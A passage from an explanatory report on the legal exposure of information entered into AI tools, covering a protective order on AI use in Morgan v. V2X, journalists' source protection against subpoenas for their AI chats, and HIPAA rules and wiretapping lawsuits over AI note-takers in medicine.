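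*Morgan v. V2X*, decided five days later, restricts AI use only for documents that a party has marked confidential. Morgan, who represented himself, complained that V2X wanted to deny him modern tools while its own law firm kept using AI. Each side proposed a clause, and Dominguez Braswell rejected both. Morgan's clause would have allowed any "secure, closed-circuit" tool whose terms excluded training and human review. She thought it dealt more with hackers than with what the provider itself might do. To her, V2X's clause seemed to follow the terms of V2X's own contracts with AI companies.

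Her clause instead requires the provider's contract to prohibit the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model, and from disclosing them to third parties unless disclosure is essential to delivering the service. Any such third party must accept obligations as protective as the court's order. The user must be able to have all the confidential information deleted on request, and must keep written proof of these terms.

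The judge admitted that this would exclude most, if not all, cheap or free mainstream tools, and that it disadvantages people who represent themselves. Business accounts that qualify may be too expensive for them or available only to organisations. But she said the risks of tools that persistently collect and store data were too serious to ignore, and that Morgan could still use AI on anything that wasn't confidential. She also warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential.

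That warning is important, although it appears in a footnote. V2X makes the first decision about which of its documents to mark, so it has some control over what its opponent can analyse with AI. The Kansas order avoids this problem, but only by restricting every document. That would be harder on someone like Morgan than on class-action plaintiffs, whose lawyers can spread the cost of a private system across many clients.

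### Checking one contract against the *Morgan* conditions

Suppose a small firm wants to use OpenAI's API to summarise V2X's confidential personnel files. The table compares OpenAI's business arrangements as of November 2026 with the conditions in the order.

| Condition | Standard API account | API with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| No training on inputs | Met, unless the firm opts in | Met, unless the firm opts in |
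| No disclosure beyond what the service needs | Doubtful, because contract moderators may see flagged samples | Mostly met, with exceptions for safety reviews |
| Third parties bound as strictly as the order requires | The firm must check the contract | The firm must check the contract |
| Deletion on request | Doubtful for abuse logs | Met where a feature stores nothing |
| Written proof | The firm must keep it | The firm must keep it |

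The first condition, on "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model," could prohibit all storage or only storage for training. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the order also requires a right to delete the information, which would be unnecessary if the provider stored nothing. On that reading, OpenAI's ordinary 30-day logs would be compatible with the condition. The firm should make sure that the promise not to train is in its contract and not just on a web page, and that none of its staff can opt in to training.

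Third-party disclosure is harder to judge. The service can't run without OpenAI's cloud suppliers, so they probably qualify as essential. It is less clear that the contract moderators do, because the model can summarise a file without them, though OpenAI could reply that it would not offer the service without moderation. OpenAI's own employees are not third parties, so the order doesn't stop them from reading the text. Morgan's rejected clause would have been stricter, because it excluded providers whose terms allowed internal human review.

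The order also has no express exception for subpoenas. A judge would presumably infer one, because no provider can promise to defy a valid court order, but the firm could ask for a term requiring OpenAI to give notice before it discloses anything.

Deletion is the weakest point of the standard account. The firm can delete stored conversations and files, but OpenAI normally deletes abuse logs on its own schedule. To be safe, the firm needs zero data retention or a written right to have the logs erased early. Even with zero data retention, it has to avoid features that store files, and it has to stop uploading confidential documents if OpenAI gives notice that it will start keeping flagged text.

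The firm should save a dated copy of the contract, the supplier list and its account settings. These would show the court what OpenAI promised, though a customer may not be able to check that the company keeps those promises. If the firm buys a legal research product that runs on OpenAI's models, it needs to do the same for the vendor, because the vendor is also an "AI provider" under any sensible reading of the order.

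## How exposed are a journalist's sources?

A reporter's sources in the United States have weaker legal protection than a lawyer's clients. No federal statute gives reporters a right to keep a source secret from a court, and the protection that most federal courts recognise does not apply to grand jury demands. Prosecutors have taken advantage of this since late 2025, several times by seeking information from a phone or internet company instead of the reporter. No court appears to have ruled on a reporter's chats with an AI assistant, so any prediction of how a judge would treat them has to rely on cases about other records.

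### The reporter's privilege

The Supreme Court has considered the reporter's privilege only once, in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Grand juries, the citizen panels that investigate crimes and decide whether to bring charges, had called reporters to testify about crimes they had witnessed. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not excuse them from testifying. The majority reasoned that reporters owe a grand jury the same evidence as anyone else, and saw too little proof that subpoenas would cut off the flow of news. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the fifth vote, added that a reporter might still refuse if the information was only remotely connected to the investigation or the authorities had no legitimate need for it.

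Some lower courts have built on Powell's opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter’s Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), at least eight federal appeals courts recognise a qualified privilege. The judge weighs the reporter's need to protect the source against the relevance of the information, the strength of the other side's interest in it, and whether the other side could get it elsewhere. Some of these courts apply the privilege only in civil cases, and at least one other appeals court rejects it altogether. None seems to recognise it before a grand jury unless prosecutors issued the subpoena in bad faith.

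That gap matters because leak investigations often use grand juries. Judith Miller, then a *New York Times* reporter, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to tell a grand jury about her confidential source in an investigation into who had exposed a CIA officer. The appeals court in Washington held that she had no First Amendment privilege under *Branzburg*. Its three judges disagreed about whether she could have a privilege under common law (rules developed by judges), but all agreed that the government's need would have outweighed any such privilege. One wrote that a less harmful or more newsworthy leak might have deserved protection.

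The qualified privilege can fail in civil cases too. A scientist is suing the government over leaks about her, and she subpoenaed the reporter Catherine Herridge for the names of her sources. When Herridge refused, a judge held her in contempt and set a fine of $800 a day. Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that investigative reporting will suffer if the Supreme Court does not take the case.

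Most states have shield laws that protect reporters. New York's gives them an absolute right to withhold a confidential source's name, while Florida's lets a judge override the reporter in some circumstances. But these laws apply mainly in state courts. A federal court uses them when deciding a dispute under state law, such as a libel suit between people from different states. In a case about federal law, such as a leak prosecution, the reporter usually can't rely on them. It is also unclear how far a law that lets a reporter refuse to answer would stop a subpoena to the company that stores the reporter's chats.

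Members of Congress have proposed federal shield laws since at least the 1970s, but none has passed. One recent bill, the PRESS Act, would also have restricted the government's ability to demand journalists' records from technology companies.

### When another company holds the records

In 2006, a federal appeals court in New York considered how the privilege applies to records that a reporter doesn't hold. Prosecutors had sought the phone records of *New York Times* reporters from the phone companies to find out who had told the reporters that the government was about to freeze the assets of two organisations it suspected of funding terrorism. The reporters had allegedly phoned the organisations, alerting them before agents arrived to search.

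In *New York Times v. Gonzales*, the court accepted that whatever protection reporters have also covers their records at a phone company, since reporters depend on phones and the records can reveal a source. But it held that *Branzburg* ruled out a First Amendment privilege, and that the government's need to keep asset freezes secret would have outweighed any common-law privilege. The court stressed that its ruling was limited to those facts.

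One judge dissented. Under the usual test, a prosecutor must show that the information is necessary and not available elsewhere. In an ordinary criminal case the reporter has only heard about the crime, but in a leak case the reporter probably witnessed it, because the leak is the alleged crime. Prosecutors will therefore nearly always pass the test in leak cases. The dissenting judge wanted them to also show that keeping the source secret would harm the public interest, taking into account the public's interest in news.

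The first half of *Gonzales* should help a reporter whose chats an AI provider stores. If she uses the assistant to transcribe interviews and sort documents, she can argue that it is part of her work, as her phone is, and that its logs can expose a source just as easily. The government could answer that she needs a phone but can transcribe recordings herself. The second half of the ruling hurts her, because a grand jury could overcome the privilege for chat logs as easily as for phone records. These are all inferences from *Gonzales*, which binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

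An investigator would also learn much more from a reporter's chats than from phone records. A phone record shows that the reporter spoke to a certain number for six minutes, while a chat log may hold a transcript of the whole conversation. Chats are harder to get, since prosecutors should need a warrant for the text but only a subpoena for phone records.

The closest recent case concerns LinkedIn. In 2025 the Justice Department obtained a court order requiring the company to produce records of every message and connection request that five *Times* reporters had sent or received over 18 months, but not the text, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *New York Times reporters' LinkedIn profiles targeted in leak investigation*. A second order barred LinkedIn from telling the reporters for a year. LinkedIn asked to inform one lawyer for the newspaper, but two judges refused.

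LinkedIn appealed the order to disclose the reporters' communications, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, and partly won on 10 November 2026. The reporters had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in the 18 months it covered, so the order would have exposed every confidential source they had messaged on LinkedIn in that time, whatever the subject. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, that it is "not appropriate for district courts to approve requests purely because" the records are easy to compile (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). The president of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the decision "a big deal" (*Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*,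 2026). In 2013, the same court had refused to let the reporter James Risen withhold a source's identity in a criminal trial.

Wilkinson's reasoning would apply well to an AI account, since a reporter who uses one assistant for everything leaves material from dozens of stories in it. But the court told the lower court to narrow the order rather than cancel it, and said that the government deserves considerable latitude in such an investigation. If investigators were looking for whoever leaked the memo to the reporter in this report's first case, a demand limited to the two weeks before her story would be narrow but would still cover the chats that could expose her source.

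The case also shows how much a reporter depends on the provider. The five reporters did not know about the demand, so LinkedIn's lawyers had to object for them. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users when the law allows, but neither promises to go to an appeals court on a user's behalf.

### The demands of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded a Biden administration rule that had largely stopped prosecutors from using subpoenas and warrants to find reporters' sources. Prosecutors have subpoenaed ten or more reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* since January 2026, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How subpoenas against journalists threaten press freedom*. It cites a count of one Justice Department subpoena in Trump's first term and three under Biden. These figures include only demands that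 became public, and a gag order can keep a demand to a provider secret for a year or more.

| Whose records or testimony | What the government wanted | Who received the demand | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Cole, freelance | Phone records (November 2025) | AT&T | Unclear whether AT&T complied |
| Cole and four *Times* reporters | 18 months of message records | LinkedIn | Lower court must narrow the order |
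| Hannah Natanson, *Washington Post* | Her devices (January 2026) | Natanson, by a home search | Judge blocked the government's search in February |
| Cole | Testimony and two years of notes (February 2026) | Cole | Still in dispute |
| *Post* and *Journal* reporters | Testimony about sources | The journalists | Withdrawn in June |
| *Times* reporters, Air Force One stories | Testimony and phone records (July 2026) | The journalists and phone companies | Withdrawn in July |

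On 8 July, the *New York Times* published the first of two stories about security concerns that had kept President Trump from flying home from Turkey on his new plane. Prosecutors subpoenaed the reporters two days later. Current Justice Department policy and a precedent involving the *Times* from two decades earlier both require such subpoenas to be a last resort, and at a hearing on 23 July, Judge Arun Subramanian asked how these could qualify. The prosecutor, Sean Buckley, replied that they were the last resort given what prosecutors knew at the time, and that the attorney general's approval can override such protections in any case. He also apologised for seeking the phone records of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses, which he blamed on faulty databases. The department withdrew the subpoenas after Subramanian said he would otherwise cancel them, according to NPR's *Justice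 Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). Deese's *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (2026) reported that Trump defended the investigation, while the judge ordered prosecutors to produce internal communications.

Cole has had less success. He and a colleague revealed in September 2025 that a 2019 Navy SEAL mission in North Korea had gone wrong and that several unarmed North Koreans had died. A magistrate judge recommended in July that the court enforce the subpoena against him, and a district judge was due to hear his objections on 19 November. If he loses, he may have to choose between naming his sources and facing heavy fines or jail, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*. The subpoena covers notes as well as testimony. If Cole had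 used an AI assistant to summarise interviews, prosecutors could argue that the chats were notes too and demand them from him directly, without a warrant to the provider.

The government mainly argues that leaking classified information is a serious crime and that a reporter may be the only witness. After the July hearing, a Justice Department spokesperson accused Subramanian of "blocking the grand jury from receiving core evidence in a national security investigation". Prosecutors can also cite *Branzburg*, which gives reporters no special exemption. The Congressional Research Service adds that a narrow privilege would discourage officials from leaking sensitive information.

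News organisations reply that people who know of wrongdoing will stop talking if reporters cannot keep promises of confidentiality, and that some of these demands extend far beyond one leak. The Cole subpoena would expose about two dozen confidential sources, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026). The committee also argues that the Espionage Act, the law behind the subpoena, is too vague to apply to journalists' sources.

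The press had a much stronger case over Air Force One, because almost no investigation exhausts its other options in two days. In Cole's case, the harder question is how much the subpoena should cover. Prosecutors investigating one article have a weak reason to demand two years of notes, but even a subpoena limited to that article would expose the people he most needs to protect.

### A search of the reporter's own devices

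FBI agents searched Natanson's Virginia home on 14 January 2026 while investigating a government contractor, and took several devices. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 prohibits the government from searching journalists' homes and newsrooms for their work materials, with limited exceptions. The prosecutor, Gordon Kromberg, knew about the Act but did not mention it in his warrant application, and said he was following department policy. In February, Magistrate Judge William Porter barred the government from searching the devices because the omission had undermined his confidence in what prosecutors told him, according to The Desk's *Freedom of Press Foundation sues DOJ to uncover legal abuses against journalists* (2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation is now suing for records that could show whether prosecutors routinely leave the Act out of warrant applications.

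Investigators who seize a reporter's laptop can obtain the AI chats on it without any request to the provider, as they obtained Bradley Heppner's chats in his fraud case. The 1980 Act should cover chats on the laptop, because it protects material held by someone who intends to publish. The Act's wording fits the same chats less well when they are on an AI provider's servers, because the provider has no such intention. Journalist Tim Burke's lawsuit may answer a similar question. He is suing over a secret search of months of emails, messages and files from his Google and Twitter accounts, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes in *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law*.

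### Prompts as evidence in a libel suit

Investigators want a reporter's AI chats to find a source, but a libel plaintiff may want them as evidence of what the reporter was thinking. David Bodney, a media lawyer who has defended news organisations for over 40 years, discussed this risk in *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, an interview published by the Howard Center, a journalism centre at Arizona State University.

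In American libel law, a public official or public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the reporter knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Bodney distinguishes this from ordinary malice, which Arizona law defines as hatred, contempt or ill will. A prompt could be evidence of either. "Find me anything that makes the mayor look like a crook" suggests ill will. The assistant's answer could be more damaging. If it warned the reporter that an invoice did not show a bribe, and she published the accusation anyway, the mayor's lawyer could argue that she knew about the problem. Bodney thinks something written at the time can persuade a jury more than a reporter's testimony two years later.

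He expects a reporter to have a better chance of protecting her prompts when she is a witness in someone else's lawsuit than when she is the defendant. A libel plaintiff has to prove the reporter's state of mind, and the Supreme Court held in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that the First Amendment does not stop the plaintiff from asking about it. The Florida ruling that gave a hotel some of Shmuley Boteach's AI chats supports the same conclusion, although that dispute was not about a reporter's confidential sources.

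These risks aren't unique to AI. Bodney compares prompts to emails, in which reporters have long made remarks they later regretted, and advises reporters to assume that everything they write while reporting could come out in court. But people may type more freely to a chatbot than to an editor.

### Deleting chats in time

Deleting chats protects sources, as long as the newsroom does it on a schedule it set in advance. Bodney considers it "terribly risky" to destroy prompts or notes just before publication in response to threats from the subject of a story. The opposing lawyer could ask the reporter in front of a jury whether she deleted them out of embarrassment.

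A journalist can also face legal penalties for deleting chats. In federal civil cases, people must keep relevant material once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If someone deletes electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, or decide the case against that person. Deleting chats to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

Bodney has suggested to some news organisations that they keep notes for as long as someone can sue, for example one year where that is the limit for libel. This makes sense for a story based on public records, where the prompts might show that the reporter was careful and fair. It is a poor rule for a story that depends on a secret source, because it gives investigators that long to ask for the file. Broadcasters could justify wiping tapes quickly because storage was expensive, and Bodney struggles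 to think of an equivalent reason for deleting prompts. Keeping promises to sources seems a reasonable one, provided that the newsroom puts it in writing before anyone complains.

Suppose a newsroom deletes all AI chats after 14 days, and on day 10 the mayor's lawyer sends a letter threatening to sue over a draft story. The newsroom has to stop deleting its chats about the mayor, even if they contain hints about a source's identity, though it can still ask the court to let it withhold the source's name. The provider may also keep its own copy for longer than 14 days, or for years if its safety software flagged the chat. A reporter can avoid this conflict only by never giving the assistant anything that points to the source.

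### What newsrooms tell their reporters

Newsrooms' AI rules mostly start from the idea that confidential information should stay out of AI tools. The Associated Press urged its staff in August 2023 not to put confidential or sensitive information into them. When *The New York Times* approved several AI products for its newsroom in 2025, it told staff not to enter confidential source information, according to the news site Semafor.

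These rules are simple but leave a lot to the reporter's judgment. A leaked memo with no name on it may not look like source information, but its wording can identify the leaker. Transcription is harder because the reporter has to hand over the whole recording before she can remove anything, and transcription companies have had leaks. A more useful rule would name the kinds of material that must never reach an outside company, including recordings of confidential sources and unpublished documents from them. It should also cover automatic notetakers in video calls, which the reporter may not have switched on herself.

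In May 2026, after news of the subpoenas to *The Wall Street Journal* over its reporting on the Iran war, the Freedom of the Press Foundation urged journalists to strengthen their digital security now and offered training. Freelancers have particular reason to take it. The *Times* is paying for Cole's defence, but many freelancers would have to find a lawyer themselves, and their AI accounts are more likely to be personal ones with consumer terms.

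### Europe and Britain

The European Media Freedom Act gives sources much clearer protection than American federal law. Since August 2025 it has prohibited EU governments from forcing journalists to disclose information that could identify a source, and from searching or spying on them to get it. Authorities can make an exception only if a law provides for it, an overriding public interest justifies it, and the measure is proportionate. A judge or another independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

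The Act also covers people who might know a source's identity because of their regular or professional relationship with a news organisation. A newsroom could argue that this includes an AI provider it has a contract with. The argument looks weaker for a reporter who uses a personal account without telling anyone. The Act binds EU governments, so it wouldn't stop American prosecutors from demanding chats from an American provider.

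In Britain, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 lets people refuse to name the source of something they published unless disclosure is necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. The European Court of Human Rights strengthened this protection in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), when it ruled that Britain had violated a trainee journalist's freedom of expression by ordering him to name his source for a story on a company's finances.

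The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also makes it very hard for police in England and Wales to get confidential journalistic material from a reporter. But the Act counts material as journalistic only while it is in the possession of someone who acquired or created it for journalism, and an AI provider that stores a reporter's transcript as part of its business probably does not qualify. Police might then need to meet only the easier test for confidential business records, which still requires a judge's order. The same transcript could therefore have less protection on the provider's server than in the reporter's own files.

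## When may a doctor put patient information into an AI tool?

An American doctor may put patient information into an AI tool if her clinic has a business associate agreement with the company that provides it, or if nothing in the text could identify the patient. Federal health privacy law doesn't require the patient's consent in either case. Recording a consultation is riskier, because some states prohibit recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. Since late 2025, patients have sued several hospital groups, alleging that AI note-takers secretly recorded them.

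### The contract that HIPAA requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health insurers and nearly all American hospitals and doctors. Under its privacy rule, they don't need a patient's permission to use the patient's information for treatment, payment or running the practice. Before giving the information to an outside company that works for them, they must sign a business associate agreement with it. The company may then use the information only as the contract and the law allow. It must protect the information, report breaches, and return or destroy everything when the contract ends, if feasible.

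A subcontractor that handles patient information for a business associate is also a business associate, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013). If the family doctor's note-taking app runs on OpenAI's API, she needs an agreement with the app's vendor, and the vendor needs one with OpenAI.

A doctor should check whether her agreement with the AI vendor lets it de-identify her patients' information. HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data, so a vendor with that right could train its models on what remains of the consultations. Under the rule reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a clinic that knows its vendor is persistently breaking the agreement must also take reasonable steps to stop it, or the clinic is breaking the rule too.

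### Which products come with an agreement?

OpenAI signs agreements for some of its products, which it lists in OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*:

| Product | Agreement available? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, with a "Regulated Workspace" |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Yes, for eligible individual clinicians |
| OpenAI API | Yes, normally with a setting called Modified Retention |
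| ChatGPT Business | No |
| ChatGPT Free and Plus | No |

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sign agreements for some of their business products, but not for their consumer chatbots.

The name ChatGPT Business could easily mislead a small practice. A practice that wants to build its own tool can accept the API agreement online without an enterprise contract, but OpenAI first requires an established history of API use. An individual clinician can accept an agreement inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

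An agreement may still allow the provider to store patient information, as OpenAI's does for API customers. It may also exclude some features. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the excluded features include "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats, and letting the assistant use a web browser in the cloud. These are off by default, but if an administrator turns them on, staff must keep patient information out of them. The agreement does cover some features that a clinic could easily misuse, such as one that publishes a website to the public internet.

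Some clinicians use AI tools without their employer's approval. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer Health surveyed more than 500 clinicians and administrators at American hospitals and health systems. Over 40 per cent knew of colleagues who used AI tools their employer had not approved, and nearly 20 per cent had used one themselves. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools to hospitals, so it has an interest in the result, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules. The survey also doesn't show how many of them entered patient information, which a doctor wouldn't need to do to ask a chatbot about a drug's usual dose.

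Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 general practitioners in Britain in February 2024 and found that 20 per cent used generative AI in their practice. Of those, 29 per cent used it to write documentation after appointments, which is hard to do without entering something about the patient.

### Why the same sentence can lose its protection

HIPAA applies only to particular organisations, so whether it protects patient information depends on who holds it. Suppose a patient's record contains the sentence "Started sertraline in May after a panic attack at work". If a nurse pastes it into the hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare account, OpenAI is a business associate and has to protect it under federal law. If the patient copies it from her online record into her own ChatGPT account, HIPAA doesn't apply, because OpenAI isn't working for any hospital. If the nurse pastes it into her personal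 account, the hospital has probably violated HIPAA, and she has broken OpenAI's terms, which prohibit using its services for protected health information without an agreement.

Patients who use consumer chatbots still have some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and a few states have their own laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023. But patients depend mainly on the chatbot company's terms.

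Patients who record their appointments with a phone app have to judge the app for themselves, while hospitals have security staff to vet the tools they buy, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Few people used these apps at the time, and downloads were often in the thousands.

### Removing the patient from the note

A doctor without an agreement can still use an AI tool if she first de-identifies the text. HIPAA gives her two ways to do this.

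The first is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, not only for the patient but also for relatives, employers and members of the household:

- names, and places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a postcode can usually stay
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
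- vehicle and device identifiers, including serial numbers
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The doctor must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what is left to identify the patient.

An invented note might read, "Ruth Calder, 92, record no. 447190. Seen 14 March 2026 after a fall on 9 March, two days after pacemaker replacement (serial no. 20817). Lives in Eastmere, Iowa, with son Peter, who owns the town's only pharmacy. Call daughter on 712-555-0148."

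| In the note | What the doctor does | Kind of identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder, Peter | Writes "the patient" and "her son" | Names |
| 92 | Writes "90 or older" | Age over 89 |
| 447190 | Deletes it | Medical record number |
| 14 March 2026, 9 March | Keeps only "2026" | Dates |
| 20817 | Deletes it | Device serial number |
| Eastmere, Iowa | Keeps only "Iowa" | Place smaller than a state |
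| 712-555-0148 | Deletes it | Phone number |

The note now reads: "Patient aged 90 or older, seen in 2026 after a fall two days after pacemaker replacement. Lives in Iowa with her son, who owns the town's only pharmacy." The two-day interval can stay because it isn't a date. Replacing the names with initials would not have been acceptable.

The pharmacy is still a problem. The list doesn't mention pharmacies, but the doctor knows that plenty of people in that part of Iowa could work out whose mother this is. HHS guidance gives a similar example of a patient whose record lists his occupation as former president of the state university. The assistant doesn't need the pharmacy to write a care plan, so she should delete that too. With an unusual disease or a widely reported accident, though, the identifying detail may be what she wants help with.

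The second way is to have an expert in statistical methods determine that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account who will receive the data and what else they could reasonably combine it with. The expert must document the analysis. This method allows the data to keep more detail, such as exact dates. It makes sense for a hospital that wants to send 50,000 notes to a research project, but not for a doctor who wants to enter one note between appointments.

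Neither way works well for a recorded consultation. The recording contains the patient's voice, and people say names and dates throughout. Software can remove these only after somebody has transcribed the recording. A clinic that uses an outside company's note-taker therefore needs an agreement with that company.

### How an AI note-taker works

A doctor usually starts the recording on a phone or tablet. The vendor's software transcribes the audio and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The signed note becomes part of the patient's medical record. In some early products, staff at an outside company checked the draft before the doctor saw it. Newer products generally skip this step.

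A consultation may therefore leave behind a recording, a transcript and a draft as well as the final note. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a patient in one of the lawsuits claims his clinic told him that the recording would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic could not delete it sooner.

The University of Vermont's health system asks patients for permission before recording starts, Stinnett Donnelly told the state's legislature in *Ambient Documentation* (2026). It tested the recording technology with 50 primary care doctors in 2024 before offering it more widely. Therapists have also started using these tools, which worries some patients and practitioners, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

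### The lawsuits over secret recording

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, in November 2025. He claims that a clinic recorded his appointment that July with Abridge, a widely used AI note-taker, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). The lawsuit also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). A consent statement that software adds to every note is poor evidence that anyone asked the patient. According to ArcaMax, Sharp said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it couldn't comment on the case.

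On 8 April 2026, three patients sued two more Californian hospital groups, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same product. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) sets out their claims. California prohibits recording a confidential conversation unless all parties consent, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. At that rate, a clinic that secretly recorded 10,000 appointments could owe $50 million. The patients also rely on California's medical confidentiality law, which sets nominal damages of $1,000 for a negligent release of records, and on the federal Wiretap Act. They allege that people outside the hospitals may review the recordings to fix problems or improve the vendor's models, but only "upon information and belief", which means they had not yet proved it.

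Sutter replied that it evaluates its technology carefully and uses it lawfully. Steve Alder points out in The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* that Abridge signs business associate agreements, so HIPAA doesn't require the patient's consent, and that the patients don't claim Sutter violated HIPAA. A hospital can therefore comply with HIPAA and still lose a lawsuit like this one. The patients claim the violation happened "at the moment of interception", as Alston & Bird puts it, so how securely the vendor stored the recording afterwards wouldn't matter.

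Two more lawsuits followed in the autumn. One accuses healthcare providers in Pennsylvania of violating the state's wiretapping law, according to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026). In the other, a mother is suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio for recording her children's visits. She claims that nobody told the family that Abridge was "capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room", according to *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (WHIO, 2026). *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the children's care included mental health services and that the mother alleges Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and describes its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant.

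The plaintiffs' chances depend a lot on the state. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone to consent to a recording. Ohio's law and the federal Wiretap Act generally require only one party's consent, which can be the doctor's. The main exception in the federal law covers someone who records in order to commit a crime or another wrong, which is hard to show when the doctor recorded to write a medical note.

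Courts reached different results in earlier cases about phone calls. In January 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that a hospice provider had used AI to record clients' calls without consent (Law360, *Hospice Provider Can’t Dodge Wiretapping, Privacy Lawsuit*, 2025). A year later, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a lawsuit against the dental company Heartland Dental and its phone platform, RingCentral, but the suit relied only on the federal act (Holland & Knight, 2026).

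Courts also ask whether the vendor is more like a tape recorder or an eavesdropper. In another case that Holland & Knight describe, it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that the call-analysis company Invoca could use the data for its own purposes, and did. If courts treat AI medical note-takers the same way, a clause letting the vendor use patients' conversations to improve its products could weaken the hospital's defence as well as the patients' privacy.

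### Asking for consent

EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* contrasts the script Abridge offers clinicians for asking permission with the lawsuits' claims that nobody asked. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare*, recommends getting and documenting consent at each visit, mentioning AI recording in general treatment forms, and putting up signs in consultation rooms. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says in its *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that consent should be separate from other paperwork and easy to withdraw, and that asking once every ten years is not enough.

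In a state that requires everyone's consent to a recording, the family doctor also has to ask the patient's husband, and ask again if the daughter comes in partway through. If anyone objects, the doctor can type the note herself. She should also be ready to stop recording if the conversation turns to something the patient didn't expect to discuss.

### What a court can obtain

HIPAA permits a doctor to disclose patient information under a court order, but only the information that the order covers. It also permits disclosure in response to a lawyer's subpoena without a judge's order, if the party requesting the information has tried to notify the patient or sought a protective order. Police can obtain records with a warrant or a grand jury subpoena. A doctor who wants to refuse a valid order therefore cannot rely on HIPAA and needs a privilege.

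Federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), a police officer, Mary Lu Redmond, had shot a man dead, and his family wanted the notes of her counselling sessions with a social worker. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient are privileged. It refused to let judges weigh the need for the evidence in each case, because patients who can't predict whether their words will stay secret are unlikely to speak freely.

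Federal law has no general privilege for other doctors. Most states have one, and federal courts apply it when state law governs the claim, as in many malpractice suits. But in a federal criminal case, or a civil case under federal law, a court can order the family doctor to hand over her records. If the vendor still has the recording, a prosecutor may hear the husband's remark about his drinking, which the doctor would never have put in her notes.

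A therapist's recording should be privileged, since the privilege covers what was said in the session. *Jaffee* is much older than AI note-takers, though, and an opponent could argue that sending the conversation to a software company gave up its confidentiality, as prosecutors argued about Bradley Heppner's chats. The therapist has a better answer than Heppner did, because her vendor has a legal duty to protect the information. HIPAA gives extra protection to a mental health professional's notes on a counselling session, but only if she keeps them separate from the rest of the record. A summary that an AI note-taker files in the patient's main record doesn't get that protection.

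Gail Renee Raphael asked a court in Washington state for the recording of a video appointment in which her doctor had said she would no longer treat her. A trial judge refused on 7 August 2026. The clinic used the recording only to prepare the written note, which the judge considered an "administrative purpose" exempt from the state's law on access to medical records, according to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA and two Washington medical associations had supported the clinic, arguing that such recordings are like dictation or handwritten notes and that litigants shouldn't be able to obtain them in discovery.

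The judge decided only whether patients can demand a recording under the access law, so a patient who sues for malpractice can still ask for it in discovery. The comparison with handwritten notes is also imperfect, because a recording includes whatever the doctor left out of her note. The New York City Bar rejected the same comparison for lawyers. The extra detail makes a recording better evidence for an injured patient, but it also increases the risk of exposing a patient's secrets. A clinic can reduce that risk by deleting each recording once the doctor has signed the note, unless it expects a lawsuit.

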